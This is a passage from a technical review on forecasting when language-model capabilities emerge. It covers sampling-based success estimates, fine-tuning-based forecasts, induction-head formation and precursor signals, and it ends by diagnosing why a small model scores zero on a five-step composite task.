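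PassUntil needs a task on which guessing almost never works, because on a four-option test the 25% a model gets by luck hides small improvements. It also overestimates rare successes when $r$ is small. If the true rate is 0.1%, stopping at the first success and recording $1/K$ gives about 0.7% on average, because an occasional early success produces a very high estimate. Waiting for two successes and recording $1/(K-1)$ would remove this bias.

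When sampling finds nothing, an evaluator may have to use an easier test. Berti and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) that uses proxy tasks, simpler evaluations whose results correlate strongly with abilities that emerge later.

### Tasks that accelerate

Hu and colleagues also tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the examples in the prompt follow deliberately unusual rules. On five of them, success grew increasingly fast as the models got larger, departing from the straight line the formula predicts. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge. Each task had only 20 test questions.

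Hu and colleagues concluded that multi-step reasoning doesn't explain this acceleration. If every step follows the formula and the task needs all of them, then

$$-\ln P = \sum_i c_i N^{-\alpha_i}.$$

The terms for quickly improving steps shrink first, so the slowest-improving step increasingly limits progress on the whole task. The whole task should therefore improve more slowly than the formula predicts, but the observed improvement was faster. The proof is sound, but it has no term for combining the steps. If the combination factor rose abruptly at some model size, improvement on a multi-step task could accelerate even though every step followed the formula.

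They suggest instead that a model contains several circuits for the same task and succeeds if the best one does. Suppose that one circuit succeeds 0.09% of the time in a small model, 0.23% in a model four times as large, and 1% in a model 64 times as large. A second circuit succeeds less than one time in a million in the small model, 0.09% of the time in the middle one, and 17% in the largest. A forecast based on the two smaller models would follow the first circuit and predict a 1% success rate for the largest model, which would actually succeed 17% of the time.

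A curve that assumes two circuits fit the accelerating tasks better, though it also has more adjustable parameters. Hu and colleagues call their test of the idea superficial, and they fit these curves after measuring all the models. So their successful forecasts cover tasks that follow the formula, not the kind of jump that is hardest to anticipate.

### Fine-tuning a model that still fails

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on examples of one task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that with fine-tuning, improvement on a task begins in weaker models, and that with more examples it begins in even weaker ones. They used this pattern to forecast when stronger models would succeed without fine-tuning.

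They measured a model's strength by its pretraining loss $L$ and described the score on a task as

$$\text{score} = A\max(E-L,\,0) + B.$$

The score stays at $B$ until the loss falls to $E$, then rises in a straight line. With $D$ fine-tuning examples, they modelled the turning point as

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

They fitted this curve to models fine-tuned on different numbers of examples. Then they extended it down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the forecast for models without fine-tuning.

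Snell and colleagues tested their forecasts with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models, on MMLU, school mathematics problems (GSM8K), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and judgements of whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA). They fitted the curve using only saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model, all of which scored near chance before fine-tuning, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. All four forecasts fell within 0.1 units of loss of the true turning point.

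To see how early the method works, they repeated the forecasts without the later copies of the small model. They could forecast the turning point from models trained with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from weaker models failed, sometimes by a wide margin. The GSM8K figure is slightly too favorable, because one forecast failed between two that succeeded. Three of the GSM8K copies had also technically passed the turning point, though they still scored under 3%.

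An error of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in scale. Snell and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 2 models on APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Without fine-tuning, even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of them. They forecast that the turning point would come at a loss about 0.15 lower, equivalent to a model with 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. This was their only forecast for an ability that no model in the series had yet shown, and it remains unverified because they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check it against.

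### What fine-tuning adds

A model that succeeds after fine-tuning may have had the ability all along and needed only to learn the format of the answers, or it may have learned the ability from the fine-tuning examples. Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out a latent ability or speeds up a change that pretraining would have produced later. Yuan and colleagues' experiments show that further training can teach a model to combine skills, so a high score after fine-tuning may be poor evidence about the original model.

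Some gains are even weaker evidence of ability, because a model can score 2.6% on GSM8K by giving the most common answer in the training data to every question. Snell and colleagues therefore allowed the flat part of the curve to sit higher after fine-tuning.

An evaluator can vary the fine-tuning examples to help determine whether the model already had the ability. If a few dozen examples that teach only the answer format are enough, it probably did. If the model needs thousands of solved problems and then succeeds only on similar ones, it more likely learned the task during fine-tuning. This distinction is important when testing whether the small model already had the subskills and lacked only a way to combine them. It may not matter for forecasting, as long as the turning point moves in a regular way.

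### Warning signs chosen afterwards

Internal measurements could in principle warn of a transition earlier than any test score. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence for such warnings is retrospective. Researchers usually choose the quantity to track only after analysing the finished mechanism, as with the measures of grokking. Nobody has yet used the learning coefficient to predict a transition before it happened, according to the review.

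*Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports that a signal computed from an image model's internal states separated a disturbed training run from a healthy one about eight epochs before a measure of accuracy did. But the researchers chose the thresholds after seeing the curves and had one run per condition, so, as they acknowledge, the result doesn't establish a detection time.

*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) tracked individual problems during reinforcement learning and found that the length of the model's solutions varied most just as accuracy rose sharply. The paper compares this with the large fluctuations near a phase transition in physics. Because the peak in variation coincides with the jump in accuracy, it does not provide advance warning. The peak could also have a simpler cause, since a model gradually switching from long solutions to short ones would vary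 most in length while it used both.

### Forecasting induction heads before training starts

Researchers have come closest to real forecasts with induction heads, whose mechanism they already understand. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the settings of a training run largely determine when the heads form. If each update uses $B$ passages of $C$ tokens, the number of updates before the heads begin to form is about

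$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}C^{0.62}}.$$

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives a time of about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. With 512 passages per update, it gives only about 780 updates but 410 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. The predicted and observed times had a correlation of 0.986, but the researchers had fitted the formula to those same runs.

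Induction heads also needed enough repetition in the text to form. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token reappeared and how reliably it was then followed by the same token as before. The fitted boundary for forming induction heads was a reliability of about 37% when reappearances made up 10% of the text, and about 89% when they made up 1%. Below the boundary, the heads didn't form by the end of training, although a longer run might have moved it.

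Someone planning a training run could use these results before it starts. But the formula depends only on the run's settings, so its output doesn't change with anything that happens during training.

### Forecasting them during a run

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different random seeds. He used the previous-token head, the first part of the induction circuit, as a precursor to forecast when individual models would become clearly better at predicting repeated text.

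The improvement came between 5,650 and 7,400 steps, and the precursor crossed its threshold a median of 975 steps earlier. Runs in which the precursor crossed sooner also improved sooner (rank correlation 0.977). The training loss ranked the runs equally well, but only 50 steps before the improvement, when the change was already under way.

Howe then fixed the rule in advance, predicting that the improvement would arrive between 825 and 1,125 steps after the precursor crossed the threshold. The prediction was right in all 10 new runs with a wider network and less repetition, and in 9 out of 10 on a different artificial language.

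He also trained networks that could not acquire the ability, because their data contained no repetition or they had only one layer. The rule raised no false alarms on these until he designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason. The precursor then appeared in all ten runs where induction could not form. He removed the false alarms by also requiring an early improvement at copying at the same moment. Other precursors could give false alarms too, since part of a circuit can form because it serves some other purpose.

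The fixed number of steps also turned out to hold only for the original settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the event. From this he derived a new rule, that the event comes at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm, and tested it on five new runs. All five fit the rule, but so small a sample is also compatible with a rule that works only 55% of the time.

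Unusually, these are real forecasts, but they cover one well-understood ability in very small networks. Howe is the only author, and he recorded his predictions in his own repository rather than with an outside body. The runs also differed little in timing, so even a constant guess of 6,500 steps would have been off by at most 900. In public checkpoints from larger models, Pythia and two generations of OLMo, the previous-token head also came before copying, but those models offered no way to test predictions for individual seeds.

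One signal Howe tested appeared to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead, but it later failed a test planned in advance because it had mostly been detecting the changes he had made to training. On algorithmic tasks, no rule he tried could predict grokking with a false-alarm rate of 5% or less. Networks that never generalised showed more apparent progress than successful networks did before their jump.

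### A zero on a five-part task

Suppose an evaluator gives a small model 200 questions, each of which requires it to find a price in a document, convert it to another currency, subtract a discount, multiply by a quantity and add a delivery charge. The model must answer without writing out the steps. It gets none of the questions right, and the evaluator wants to know why.

The search naturally starts with testing each subskill separately. The evaluator gives the model the correct result of each earlier step and asks only for the next one. If a model gets each step of a five-step task right 30% of the time and has no other problem, it should complete the whole task 0.24% of the time, which gives it a 61% chance of scoring zero on 200 questions. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it should complete the task 59% of the time, and a score of zero needs another explanation.

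| Likely cause | Score on each part | Whole-task successes in 2,000 attempts | Ten training runs | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low product | About 30% | About 5 | Similar results | Helps by improving the parts |
| Missing combination step | About 90% | Far fewer than 1,180 | May differ | Practice at combining other skills helps |
| Skill network below its threshold | About 90% | None, unless the parts happen to be linked | Similar results on the same data | Examples that link two groups of skills help with unseen pairs across them |
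| Unfinished plateau | High on everything except the part still being learned | Few or none | Some learn it sooner than others | Helps, but so does more ordinary training |
| Insufficient depth | About 90% | None above guessing | All fail beyond a similar length | Helps little unless the model learns to write out steps |

Real cases will be less clear than this. If one part is still on its plateau, for example, its low score also lowers the product, so the evaluator would need to track that part during further training to tell the two apart.

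### What a failed search for a precursor allows

If the model succeeds at each subskill 30% of the time and the subskills are independent, it has only a 0.8% chance of failing all 2,000 attempts. If it did fail them all, the evaluator could reject the simple product, but could only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the combination factor is below about 0.6. Lowering that limit to 0.1 would take about 12,300 consecutive failures. With subskills at 90%, the same 2,000 failures would put the combination factor below about 0.003.

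Even if combining is the problem, fine-tuning may fail to help because there are too few examples or the model is too weak to learn from them. Snell and colleagues' method stopped working when they used only weaker models, although stronger models in the same family later learned the tasks. A failure shows that this much training was not enough for this model, but it doesn't show when the ability will appear.

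When a skill network is below its threshold, the theory predicts that the model will fail on random pairs of skills, so an evaluator learns almost nothing from those failures. Testing pairs whose skills appear together in the training data is more informative. If the model does well on each skill alone but still fails on these pairs, missing links in the network can't fully explain the failure.

An unfinished plateau is harder to rule out. If none of ten runs learns the task, the chance of success in a given run could still be as high as 26%. A flat internal signal is also weak evidence, because the evaluator may be measuring the wrong thing or have too few examples to detect slow growth. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* showed how small such a signal can be in any one batch.

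Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They followed ten runs of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Some small models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, while every run with 160 or 410 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. For several tasks, they took the first saved copy of a model that succeeded and transferred the attention patterns of up to 16 heads to the copy before it, which had failed. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the rest of the earlier model was nearly ready to do the task.

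The transfer requires a model that has already succeeded, so it can't produce a forecast. But Baherwani and colleagues also used an artificial task in which they knew which tokens mattered, and a new model learned it almost immediately when they steered its attention towards those tokens from the start. An evaluator who knows which tokens matter in the five-part task could try the same thing there. If the model still fails, attention was not the only obstacle.

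A network with too little capacity may show no precursors under any test. *Large Language Models and Emergence* points out that no theory yet predicts which tasks need only a larger model and which need a qualitative change in its internal structure. So if a small model shows no precursors, the ability may still appear in the next larger model, or it may never appear.

A model with too few layers for the task should also fail in every run, but so should one that could represent the solution and hasn't learned it, as with the Qwen3 models on He and colleagues' rotation problem. Shorter versions of the price question would help to distinguish these cases. If models with more layers but the same number of parameters can consistently follow more steps, depth is probably the limit. We then couldn't use the zero on all five parts to predict how a deeper model would do, or how the same model would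 do if it could write out its work.
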